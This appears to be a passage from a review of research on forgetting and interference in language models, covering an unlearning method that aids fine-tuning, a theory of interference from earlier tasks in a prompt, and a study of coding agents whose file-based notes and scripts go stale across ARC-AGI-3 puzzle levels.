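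One method made a language model forget material from one subject while it learned another. The model first answered questions on the subject with material to forget, so the text it unlearned came from its own knowledge. The method then estimated how strongly learning each answer would pull the model's weights away from values that suit the new subject, counting the weights most important to that subject more heavily. For every seven examples it learned, the model unlearned one of the most conflicting answers through a training step that raised the loss on that answer.

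Unlearning one subject before learning another improved accuracy on the new subject in 18 of the 20 pairs. The largest gain was in mathematics, where unlearning dentistry raised accuracy from 19.7% to about 21.8%. When the model unlearned a mix of all the other subjects, average accuracy over the five tasks rose from 39.1% to 40.9%. In the two pairs that did not improve, the model learned dentistry after unlearning elementary science or psychology. Jiang and colleagues attribute these failures to a shortage of answers that conflicted strongly with the new task.

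These gains are small, and they don't show that pretraining hurts a new task overall. That would take a comparison with a model trained from scratch, which would almost certainly do far worse on these questions. They also don't show that dentistry knowledge interferes with arithmetic, because unlearning steps may help for a more general reason, such as keeping the model from fitting the fine-tuning examples too closely. Unlearning random text instead of the conflicting answers would help separate the two explanations.

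### Interference with frozen weights

A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without changing any weights. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (Li, Ding and Hu, 2026) shows that earlier tasks in a prompt can harm later ones. It analyses a simplified attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information from earlier tokens, on a series of linear prediction tasks. For each new task, the layer averages over the examples of all the tasks so far. If the first task's correct weight is 1 and the second's is −1, the average is 0, the same compromise that joint training reaches on the contradictory pair in the two-weight model. Longer contexts help when the tasks are similar and can hurt when they are not. Full-sized models have more selective attention, so the theory explains how the harm can arise but doesn't establish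 how large it is in practice.

Agents can also keep their memory in files. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) studies agents that play 25 puzzle games without instructions. A frozen language model controls each agent by writing and running short programs. Each game is a series of levels, and the rules that worked on one level may fail on the next. The agent keeps only the scripts and notes it writes. Separate software logs every move and its result, and the agent can search this log but not edit it.

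In one game, the horizontal control that brings two markers together on level 4 moves them apart on level 5 and together again on level 6. All three runs with the strongest model, Claude Opus 5, wrongly assumed on level 5 that the controls worked as they had on level 4. The level 4 log contained no evidence against this assumption because it was true on that level.

To fix the mistake, the agents in two of the runs rewrote their scripts to take the direction as an input each time they ran. Both agents tried each direction on level 6 and found the right one within a few actions. In the third run, the agent replaced the old direction with the new one and used that on level 6, where it was wrong again. The notes in all three runs recorded the reversal as a correction, but none described the direction as something to check on every level.

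Adding a note leaves the old ones intact, so new knowledge does not overwrite old knowledge as it does in shared weights, but the notes only grew. In another game, the agent wrote that the player's piece was two cells wide, later called this wrong, and then returned to the original claim. Both claims stayed in the file, 65 lines apart, with nothing to show which was current. The agent could resolve such contradictions only by checking the log. An earlier agent could not do this because it had compressed its memory into summaries, reducing 2,416 entries to 106 and listing a guess about a movement limit among the confirmed rules.

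Scripts went out of date as quickly as notes, but the agents mostly discarded them. The agents neither reused nor rewrote 74% of the 2,319 scripts written before a change of level. When they did rewrite one, they usually kept the game's general rules and replaced the details of the level. Discarding a script did little harm because the agent could rebuild it from the log.

The stale rule was also easy to correct. The third run made the mistake twice and still cleared all 183 levels across the 25 games. Runs with a much weaker model made the same kind of error and cleared between 34 and 42 levels, but they differed from the strong runs in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to stale rules. In one of the weaker model's runs, the agent started with a script that took the step size as a parameter, then hard-coded it on the next level.

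Keeping memory outside the weights therefore stops new learning from erasing the old rule, but the agent can still apply that rule where it is false. Making the rule's direction a parameter works like adding a task label. The agent still has to find the right value on each new level, which it can do only by trial and error.
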